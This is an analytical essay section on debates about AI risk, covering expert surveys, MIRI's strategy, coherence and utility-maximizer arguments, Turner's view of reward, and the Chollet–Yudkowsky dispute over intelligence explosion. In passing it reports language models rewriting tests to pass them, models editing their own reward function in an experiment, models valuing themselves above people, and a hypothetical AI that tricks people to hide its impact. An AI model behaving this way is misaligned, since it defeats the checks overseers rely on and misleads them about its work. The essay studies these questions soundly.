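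This was a decisive objection to the poll. Dafoe and Russell were less careful with their own numbers. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents put the chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at 15 percent or more. But only 29 of the 100 replied, and a bad outcome could fall far short of extinction. Dafoe and Russell also suggested that Etzioni could have written in his headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI was "inevitable", but those fellows had only said they expected it at some point.

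They illustrated the danger of assuming a technology won't work with the example of the physicist Lord Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Eminent experts can be wrong about the future of their own field, but one case doesn't show how often they are, and experts have also dismissed many inventions that never worked.

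In his published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting a fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that "time will tell" but did not defend the inference that superintelligence poses no danger because it is far off.

### Alexander's list of worried researchers

A year before the poll, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam had looked for expert opinion more simply, by quoting researchers in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), on the blog Marginal Revolution. He noted that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. The researchers he quoted, beginning with Etzioni, were not worried.

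Scott Alexander replied the same month with his own list, "AI Researchers on AI Risk". It included Russell; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; and Jürgen Schmidhuber, known for his work on neural networks. The list was a good answer to anyone who thought only outsiders worried about AI.

Alexander's examples could not show how common the worry was, because he had picked people for being worried, just as Naam had picked people who weren't. Yet Alexander concluded that skeptics and believers across the field held nearly the same position, since both opposed panic and bans on research, and both thought a few bright people should start working on the problem. This made the experts sound closer to agreement than they were. Some skeptics did support starting that work, but Ng had said only a few months earlier that it was not productive.

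### The surveys by Grace and colleagues

In 2016, the year of Etzioni's poll, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues began to measure opinion more systematically. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied, as Alexander reported on his blog Slate Star Codex. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Concern was therefore common among researchers, but according to AI Impacts, only nearly half wanted more safety research, and 11 percent thought it already got too much priority.

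The team repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported on the 2023 round, which invited researchers who had published in six venues instead of two. The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

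| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Date for human-level AI | Median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

The date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the last two.

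In 2023, 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. Alexander (2026) reported in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In the same survey, 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority.

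The dates are less reliable than the table suggests. Survey respondents also forecast when machines would be able to take over every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two forecasts should be close together, but in 2023 the combined forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. By quoting only one of these dates, a writer could make researchers seem to expect such machines fairly soon or only in the distant future.

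Critics of the extinction figures suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to reply. *Scientific American* published an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and a reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought that researchers who weren't concerned might never have opened the survey.

Grace answered in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for everyone else.

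This makes it unlikely that safety enthusiasts produced the result, but also means that many respondents were guessing. Someone who can't remember thinking about a question may write "5 percent" to mean "unlikely". The surveys are good evidence that most AI researchers won't rule out a catastrophe, but weak evidence about how probable one is.

Experts also disagree with each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent. In Grace's 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but many of these optimists still saw a real chance of disaster. Readers of Naam's list or Alexander's would not have expected that combination.

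Support for slowing down has since become common. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signers chose themselves, so their number has the same weakness as Alexander's list. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

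### Was it too early to worry?

Russell's reply has held up. He claimed that a long-term risk "can still be cause for immediate concern", and that the time a solution needs matters as much as the time available. This was sound when he wrote it and would have been just as sound if AI research had then stalled for fifty years, because he did not predict when powerful AI would arrive.

The fellows in Etzioni's poll have not been proved wrong either. They were right that nobody would build superintelligence within 10 years, and the answer "more than 25 years" cannot be confirmed until 2041. But the idea that people could safely wait until experts saw the problem coming now looks weaker, because expert forecasts hardly changed for six years and then moved 13 years closer in a single year. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts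 with 18 months of actual progress. He found that AI experts had expected too little progress, that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) had done worse, and that leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic.

Ng's guess of hundreds or thousands of years now looks very poor. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

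### Did starting early help?

Ng also claimed that early work would not be productive. MIRI's record is a test of that claim, because MIRI started earlier than almost anyone. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky invited Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to explain their plans to two doubters: the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic but did not yet work in the technology industry.

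In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky described a plan to gather people who could work through the theoretical problems and raise money to pay them. Paul Christiano, for instance, was developing "probabilistic metamathematics", a way for a logical system to assign probabilities to statements about itself. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing such results to an AI project thirty years later. He thought its programmers would have to design for safety from the beginning.

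Muehlhauser made a good forecast in that conversation. He said the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But MIRI wanted to work out a different design instead of studying how to make such a system safe. It sought a design whose behavior it could guarantee, as engineers do when they choose the structure of autopilot software.

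Amodei and Steinhardt questioned this choice. Amodei asked about a vision system, perhaps a neural network from Google, and doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody fully understood some of its parts. Yudkowsky was content to include a part that only recognized things, but he was much more nervous about learned parts that chose actions, especially if they could change the AI itself. Steinhardt suspected that more safety research would let developers add safety later, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the right skills for the work.

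MIRI's later statements favor the doubters. In its update for 2020, the institute reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017 and said its leaders were looking for more promising ones. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought the field was very unlikely to learn how to control smarter-than-human AI in time to prevent human extinction. An organization has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own program, so these statements deserve weight.

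They also fit Russell's formula uncomfortably well. If safety needs several decades of research and dangerous AI arrives within two decades of 2014, people who began that year began too late. MIRI could be right about how long the research takes and still have spent much of its time on work that didn't help.

That work had some merit. Nobody could be sure in 2013 that the theoretical approach would disappoint, and an important problem can be worth attempting even if the attempt fails. MIRI's researchers also produced some original mathematics, including a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Developers have found little use for it in training language models.

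Safety researchers who experimented on the machine learning of their day did better. In July 2017, Amodei said in a podcast that Alexander quotes that he and Christiano were OpenAI's whole safety team, with a third person about to join. That year, the two of them and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by training a reward model on about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips.

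Researchers later applied the same method to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Work that began partly out of concern for safety became a standard way to make AI systems follow instructions. It is hard to call that work unproductive, even though it wasn't a pure gain for safety. It also made chatbots much more attractive products, and Christiano now worries about models that learn to game their graders.

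MIRI may deserve a little of the credit, since Christiano had worked on its mathematics and Amodei had argued with its leaders before either joined OpenAI. Nobody can say whether they would have taken up the problem without MIRI. Ng was right that people can start on a problem before they know enough to make progress, but wrong that 2015 was too soon. The backflip experiment came only two years later and relied on deep learning, which Ng was then developing at Baidu.

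## The 2016 and 2017 talks: would a capable AI maximize one fixed goal?

Around the time Christiano and Amodei began training reward models at OpenAI, MIRI's leaders were still explaining the danger of AI by describing a machine that maximizes a goal somebody has written down. Yudkowsky did so in a May 2016 talk at Stanford University, and MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript. Soares (2017) adapted the talk for an audience at Google in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*.

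Skeptics such as Pinker doubted that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would give it a mad goal. Yudkowsky agreed that AI developers are not "cackling villains". He thought they would choose a goal that sounded harmless, and that the machine would pursue it to an extreme nobody had foreseen.

### Harmless goals with strange maximums

Yudkowsky said that Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed at an early conference on superintelligence that an AI should try to compress data about its surroundings as much as possible. Schmidhuber reasoned that science and art both find patterns, and that a pattern lets you describe the same data more briefly. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI could score better by building a device that produces long encrypted strings, which look random, and then reveals the key. With the key, the AI could compress a huge amount of data to almost nothing without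 anyone learning any science.

This is a good answer to the claim that an expert would never choose a bad goal. Soares added a real case in a footnote. Two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that oscillates. The program's design did not use the capacitor on the chip, but turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up an oscillation from the test equipment. Even this very simple program found a solution its makers had not imagined.

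Yudkowsky also described how developers might miss the problem in testing. In his fable, programmers build an AI to make people smile, and at first it does so by making them happy. When it gets smarter, it thinks of injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving drugs. When it gets smarter still, it plans to make people's brains produce their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. Yudkowsky said he did not mean this as the most likely outcome. But he was sure of the general lesson that a utility function with five patches on it is "going to blow up when it's smarter", and said "There's no way around that."

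### The broom and the cauldron

Both speakers illustrated the extreme with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until it floods the workshop. Yudkowsky imagined a robot whose utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This function leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as whether the workshop floods or somebody dies.

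The broom's goal has a second, less obvious fault. Although the broom gets no extra points for extra buckets, it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, and a maximizer will keep working to reduce even the smallest doubt. Soares said that a broom that was 99.9 percent sure would "always try to find ways" to use its spare resources to become more certain.

Suppose that one trip gives a 99 percent chance that the cauldron is full, because the broom may have misjudged the water level. Suppose also that each further trip removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. After *n* trips,

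chance that the cauldron is full = 1 − 0.1^(*n*+1)

A full cauldron has a utility of 1, so this chance is also the expected utility. The last column of the table shows the expected utility if each trip subtracts 0.001.

| Trips | Expected utility, no cost | Gain from the latest trip | Expected utility, 0.001 per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9969 |
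| 4 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99599 |

The tenth trip raises the chance that the cauldron is full by only 9 in 100 billion. Without a penalty for extra trips, the broom will still make that trip and every one after it, even though its goal is only to fill one cauldron.

### Three ways to stop the broom

With a penalty of 0.001 per trip, the broom stops after two trips, because a third would gain it only 0.0009. Even a penalty as small as 0.00001 per trip makes it stop after four.

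This works only if the penalty covers everything the broom might do. Otherwise it may build a second broom to guard the cauldron. Yudkowsky therefore considered penalizing the machine for all its effects on the world, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But he found that a machine that cured a patient's cancer could reduce its measured impact by making sure the patient died anyway, or could trick people into thinking it had done nothing. These are serious problems for a powerful machine that maximizes its score minus the penalty.

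If programmers instead tell the broom to accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success, one trip is enough. A plan with a hundred trips, which would cause a flood, also passes, but the broom no longer has a reason to prefer it. The programmers would have to build this threshold into the way the broom chooses plans. If they only changed the score, so that the broom got 1 point for reaching a 95 percent chance of success, a maximizer might work forever to make certain that it had reached it.

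The third possibility is that the broom doesn't calculate expected utility at all. Suppose that developers train a neural network on many attempts to fill cauldrons, with a reward of 1 whenever the cauldron ends up full. Making a second trip rather than stopping at one changes the result in 9 of every 1,000 attempts, so the network might learn to make it. Making a tenth trip rather than stopping at nine changes the result in only 9 of every 100 billion, so training could hardly teach the network to do that. The network would probably learn a habit such as pouring, checking and leaving. It might fail in an unfamiliar workshop, perhaps by pouring forever into a cauldron with a hole, but it would have no general drive toward certainty. A network that had learned to plan could be more like the original broom, since a planner can work out the value of a trip it has never tried.

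Soares knew that a maximizer was not the only option. He wanted a system that would "not try too hard", and he listed ways to build one among the open research problems. He also said that researchers might find a way for a system to achieve goals without optimizing an objective "in the traditional sense". The broom story is a sound warning to anyone who writes a utility function and attaches a powerful planner to it, but it gives little evidence about whether people would build AI that way.

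### Money pumps

Yudkowsky had an argument meant to cover those other people as well. He thought any sufficiently advanced agent would act as if it had a utility function, whether or not its programmers had given it one.

The argument starts with a traveler who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If she will pay $10 for a ride to a city she prefers, she will ride from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. She will then have $30 less and be ready to go around again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. To avoid it, she has to rank the cities in an order that doesn't loop.

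Yudkowsky's other example involves risk. Most people would take a certain $1 million over a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most would also take a 45 percent chance of $5 million over a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If U is a person's utility function and getting nothing is worth 0, these choices mean that

U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million)

0.45 × U($5 million) > 0.5 × U($1 million)

Doubling both sides of the second line gives the opposite of the first, so no utility function fits both choices. Yudkowsky showed how to profit from someone who makes them. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip that decides whether the game goes on. Before the flip, the person pays a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble. If the game goes on, the person pays another penny to switch back.

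Developers will try to remove such wasteful behavior from their machines. Yudkowsky concluded that once they have removed most of it, advanced agents "will behave as if they have coherent probability distributions and consistent utility functions".

The examples don't support such a general conclusion. A money pump needs somebody who keeps offering the trades and an agent that keeps accepting them. The traveler could notice the pattern and stay at home, or she might never meet a driver willing to take her around the circle. The machine's developers would have little reason to remove a flaw that never caused a loss.

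### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematics behind the argument is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among gambles and has four conditions:

1. *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
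3. *Independence*: mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The choices about $1 million and $5 million break this condition.
4. *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

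Money pumps are not part of the theorem, and the theorem doesn't imply that any real machine will meet its conditions. It also puts almost no restrictions on the utility function. An agent that assigns utility 1 to sitting still and 0 to everything else can satisfy all four conditions, and so can one that wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. The theorem doesn't determine which of them somebody will build, or whether the agent's preferences will be the same next week.

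### Shah's utility function for any behavior

Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, pressed this point in 2018. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a superintelligence would look coherent to us, since it could find and repair any flaw that we could see. He denied that this made it dangerous, because some utility function fits any behavior whatever. Write *h* for everything that has happened so far and *a* for the next action:

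U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches maximizes this function perfectly, because it gets a point every time it does what it was going to do anyway. Similarly, the traveler's choices are coherent if she values riding around the three cities, because then she spent her $30 on rides she wanted.

Shah argued that intelligence itself doesn't imply that an AI will pursue goals. He did not dispute a separate reason for expecting AI to pursue goals, which is that people are likely to build it that way.

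Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, called an agent *goal-directed* if it consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. She replied that pressure toward coherence can make some behaviors more probable even if it rules none out. A robot that values twitching is possible, but most developers would not end up with one if they kept removing waste from a useful machine.

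John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more mathematical reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They assumed that an agent is rewarded only for the final state of the world. Shah's trick then fails. If the reward depends only on whether the cauldron is full at midnight, a broom that could have filled it but left it empty was not maximizing. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that the result depends on this assumption, and that any behavior is optimal for some set of rewards if rewards can be given at every step.

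Other defenders argued that if developers reward a machine for its results, one that runs in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit. This is a good reason to expect AI that pursues results. But it is a reason of the second kind, about what people build, and Shah had not disputed it. He later came to think goal-directed AI was more likely, because deep reinforcement learning looked more promising than he had expected.

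Shah was right about the narrower question. The money pump shows that an agent with a goal should pursue it consistently, but not that a capable system will have a goal about the state of the world. The cauldron story depends on the system having such a goal.

### Thornley's preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Safety writers often said that certain theorems prove that an agent must maximize expected utility or else follow a plan that is worse by its own standards. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and argued that none of them proves this, because some don't deal with such losses and others assume completeness.

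Thornley's example shows that completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent always has to choose something. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. Many people still wouldn't prefer it, so they have a *gap* in their preferences. No utility function can represent a gap, because it would have to give the egg and the album equal scores, and the extra dollar would then raise the egg's score above the album's.

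Thornley argued that an agent with gaps can avoid a money pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, someone who starts with the egg and a dollar might trade both for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. They would have lost a dollar, though neither trade went against their preferences. With the policy, they refuse the second trade and keep the album. Under some assumptions about foresight, the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences.

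One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" and thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. Others said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously a coherence theorem, because it shows that an agent with four reasonable properties acts like a maximizer. This dispute is mostly about wording. Whatever the paper is called, Thornley's example shows that an agent can protect itself from this kind of loss without having a utility function.

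Thornley's objection has limits too. He did not defend the traveler's circular preferences or show that developers will produce AI with gaps in its preferences. An AI with a gap between the egg and the album might also be dangerously determined to get something else. But Yudkowsky said that advanced agents *will* behave as if they have consistent utility functions, and Thornley described a sensible way for an advanced agent to behave otherwise.

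### Turner on what reward does

Alex Turner, whose doctoral thesis was on reinforcement learning, asked in 2022 how training would give a network a goal. He argued that reward is not what a trained system tries to optimize. He thought many researchers assumed that a system trained with rewards would come to want reward, as if the reward function became a utility function inside the network.

In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever calculations just led the robot to the can, and those calculations are about trash. When the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a plan to do so. Turner compared reward to a chisel, because it shapes the network but doesn't necessarily become the network's goal.

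This is a strong reason to doubt that the cauldron story describes trained AI. In the story, the broom's goal is exactly the function Mickey wrote, but a trained broom would have whatever mix of habits and aims had led it to fill cauldrons during training.

It counts less against Soares, who had used MIRI's comparison with evolution to make a similar point in 2017. He expected an AI trained as a "black box" to end up with a goal that matched its developers' objective in training and diverged sharply from it elsewhere. Turner used evolution in much the same way but drew a more hopeful lesson, that developers could stop looking for a goal that would be safe to maximize and instead work on strengthening good habits of thought.

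Some critics replied that few experts had made the mistake Turner described, and others that his argument applied only to certain training methods. The most common objection came later, when language models began to cheat on their tests, which looked like a desire for reward. Turner answered that rewriting a test is an unintended way to do a task, which is not the same as trying to control the reward signal itself. In an Anthropic experiment, a model given chances to change its own reward function did so in far fewer than 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

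Turner's distinction is sound, but it doesn't help a programmer whose tests the model has rewritten. He also gave up one of his original arguments, which assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

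### Consistent opinions

Researchers can now measure some of this in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two events at a time and told it to reply with only "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. They then repeated the questions with the order reversed, so that a model that always said "A" would not seem to have strong preferences.

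The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. They gave each event *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for answers that vary. The model's chance of preferring *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

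Larger models fit this pattern better and were less likely to have circular preferences like the Berkeley traveler's. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all groups of three events. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AIs already have value systems and reported some disturbing ones, including cases where models valued themselves above people.

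The low rate of circular preferences is impressive and is some evidence for Yudkowsky's expectation that more capable systems become more coherent. But the conclusion about value systems goes further than the method allows. A model that had only learned which events people usually prefer would also rank them consistently. The main method also records only what a model says it prefers, not whether it would act to bring those events about.

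The test also required an answer of "A" or "B", with no way to indicate a lack of preference. This makes Thornley's gaps hard to detect, yet the researchers took the larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness. A better test would improve one option slightly, as with the dollar and the egg, and check whether the answers changed.

### Inconsistent mistakes

A study from January 2026 looked at what models do when they fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model's errors look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like random blunders. They divided the errors into two parts:

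error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the consistent part of a model's error, as when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Variance* is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers defined *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so 0 means that all of the error is consistent and 1 means that none of it is.

A larger model can be both more accurate and more incoherent than a smaller one. Suppose the small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and the larger one has an error of 0.20, of which 0.12 is variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error that is variance, rises from 25 to 60 percent, although the consistent part of the error falls from 0.30 to 0.08.

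The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

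As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget reduced the incoherence somewhat, and so did combining several attempts. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

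This is some evidence against the claim that AI becomes more coherent as it becomes more capable, at least on long and difficult work, where the broom's single-mindedness would matter most. But the measurements need questions with known right answers, and such questions give a model little opportunity to pursue an aim of its own. The share of errors that are random also doesn't measure how harmful the consistent errors are. The models tested were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Yudkowsky was talking about AI far more advanced than either.

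The two studies are compatible, because a model can give steady opinions about parrots and property rights and still make a different mistake each time it attempts a long programming task. Neither pattern looks much like the behavior of a fixed-goal maximizer, which would need a stable ranking of outcomes and would have to act on it reliably.

### MIRI's new wording

In 2025 MIRI published "The Problem", a new introduction to its views that no longer bases its case on circular preferences or a utility function of 1 and 0. "The Problem" predicts that a superintelligence is "very likely" to show goal-oriented behavior, meaning only that the machine keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term result. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which protects its pieces and adjusts to its opponent's moves because doing so helps it win.

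To support the prediction, MIRI repeats the economic argument for building agents and adds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. This claim about getting difficult things done clearly improves on the earlier one about consistent preferences. Shah's twitching robot is not a counterexample to the new claim, because the robot accomplishes nothing. The rapid growth in the length of tasks AI agents can finish also supports the new claim more directly than the money pump supported the old one.

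MIRI still holds that the AI's goals would be wrong and the result would be lethal. It now puts more weight on the fact that developers train AI without understanding what goes on inside it, which was already part of Soares's talk. MIRI has dropped the cauldron example, but to conclude that an AI would remake the world, it still has to assume that at least one of the AI's goals has no natural end. Stockfish pursues victory relentlessly but stops when the game is over, just as one of Drexler's services would stop when it had finished its job. Skill at long tasks doesn't guarantee a goal without an end either.

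Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book relies on "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies" (Barnett et al., 2025). The description fits much of the 2016 talk, which used taxi rides and a cartoon to support a prediction about every sufficiently advanced agent. The claim about long tasks is easier to test, because researchers can give agents increasingly long jobs and see whether the agents begin to carry aims from one job to the next.

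## Chollet: could AI rapidly improve itself?

MIRI's newer argument, like the earlier cauldron story, is about a machine far more capable than any person. Safety writers had long expected such a machine to arrive suddenly, through an intelligence explosion in which each AI builds a better one.

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, published an essay in November 2017 against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. Yudkowsky quoted its title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but Chollet's website lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", which is a weaker claim, although Chollet often makes the stronger one in the essay.

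### Chollet's essay

Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because each animal's intelligence is specialized for the life it leads. A human brain placed in an octopus's body, he said, might not survive for more than a few days. He also pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. He concluded that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent just by improving the brain, any more than a factory can raise its output just by speeding up the conveyor belt.

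He also thought that most of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, computers, science and other people. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language and never learned to read. Even today, he argued, people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world. Chollet expected civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI over a very long time. Asked whether such an AI could then build one greater than itself, he answered, "No, no more than any of us can."

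His last argument was that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice", because when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Good robots help to make better robots, large empires can conquer more land, and rich investors have more to invest, yet none of these has led to explosive growth. Scientists have to study for longer as knowledge grows, and they find it harder to coordinate. He held that science had advanced at a roughly linear pace despite exponentially growing investment.

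### Where Yudkowsky argued and where he asserted

Yudkowsky replied nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He was more courteous than most people in these disputes. He only checked whether Chollet's arguments were valid and said he was not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, so he could succeed just by finding the gaps in Chollet's reasoning.

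Chollet had supported his claim about general intelligence with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky pointed out that the real world doesn't present us with all possible problems equally often. It has patterns, and some methods can learn many more of them than others. His example was an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased:

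chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a chance of one half. After four heads in a row it gives five-sixths, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds. A fixed rule might instead always give heads a 73 percent chance. If the coin does land heads 73 percent of the time, the first rule does about as well as the fixed one after a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, the first rule's estimate moves toward 7 percent, while the fixed rule stays at 73 percent. A person is more general still, and will notice that a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, when the first rule would only estimate that a third of the flips are heads.

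This fully answers the argument from the theorem, because one method can be more general than another in our world even if neither is better in a world of pure noise.

Yudkowsky also had a good answer to Chollet's octopus example. Every learner needs some experience of its situation, but Chollet had not shown that it needs a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. Language models have since provided partial support for both men's views. They became useful at a very wide range of tasks without having a body, but they learned from the written record of human civilization, where Chollet had said most of our intelligence lies.

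Chollet had claimed that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined making AI researchers think a thousand times faster without giving them faster computers. He thought progress might speed up only 50-fold, but that this would still show that brains were a bottleneck. The direction of this argument is right, but he gave no basis for the number. By Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human reviewers, a 50-fold gain is possible only if less than 2 percent of the work has to wait for something other than thinking. Yudkowsky allowed for researchers switching to smaller experiments, which would reduce the waiting, but he didn't show that they could reduce it that far.

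Yudkowsky needed only one counterexample to refute Chollet's claim about exponential growth as stated, and he chose the world economy. It has grown exponentially for a long time because people find ways around shortages. However, an economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, so exponential growth need not be explosive. His comparison with a nuclear weapon was more useful. Bombs and investment portfolios both involve feedback, but neutrons in a bomb multiply in a tiny fraction of a second, so the fact that many feedback loops are slow doesn't mean a new one will be.

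Elsewhere he broadly agreed that recent science had advanced at a linear pace, but blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and did not expect a single AI to have the same trouble. He gave no evidence for either claim. He also asked why an AI that could design proteins to order would not simply build its own self-copying machines and stop depending on the human economy. AI has since become excellent at predicting the structures of proteins, and biologists use it to design new ones, but they still need laboratories to make and test them. Those programs are narrow tools, so they don't settle what a superintelligence could do, but they do show that solving the problem on a computer is only part of the work.

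### Chimpanzees and von Neumann

Chollet's remark about people with high IQs got the best reply. Yudkowsky noted that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Humans all have nearly the same design, so the differences between them are little evidence of what a different design could do. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets either, but that was no reason to conclude that humans would never walk on the Moon.

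That is why we can't infer a limit on AI from human geniuses. Yudkowsky also used chimpanzees to answer several of Chollet's other points, including the claim that an individual's environment limits its intelligence. He replied that chimpanzees have environments too, and this didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that a better brain can eventually lead to vastly greater power, but weak evidence that this happens quickly, which was the point in dispute. Humans had brains much like ours for most of their existence without building anything more complicated than a spear or a boat. Reaching the Moon took thousands of years of accumulated knowledge and the work of hundreds of thousands of people. A defender could answer that an AI would start with all of our accumulated knowledge and could think much faster, but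 the argument would then rest on those advantages rather than on the comparison with chimpanzees.

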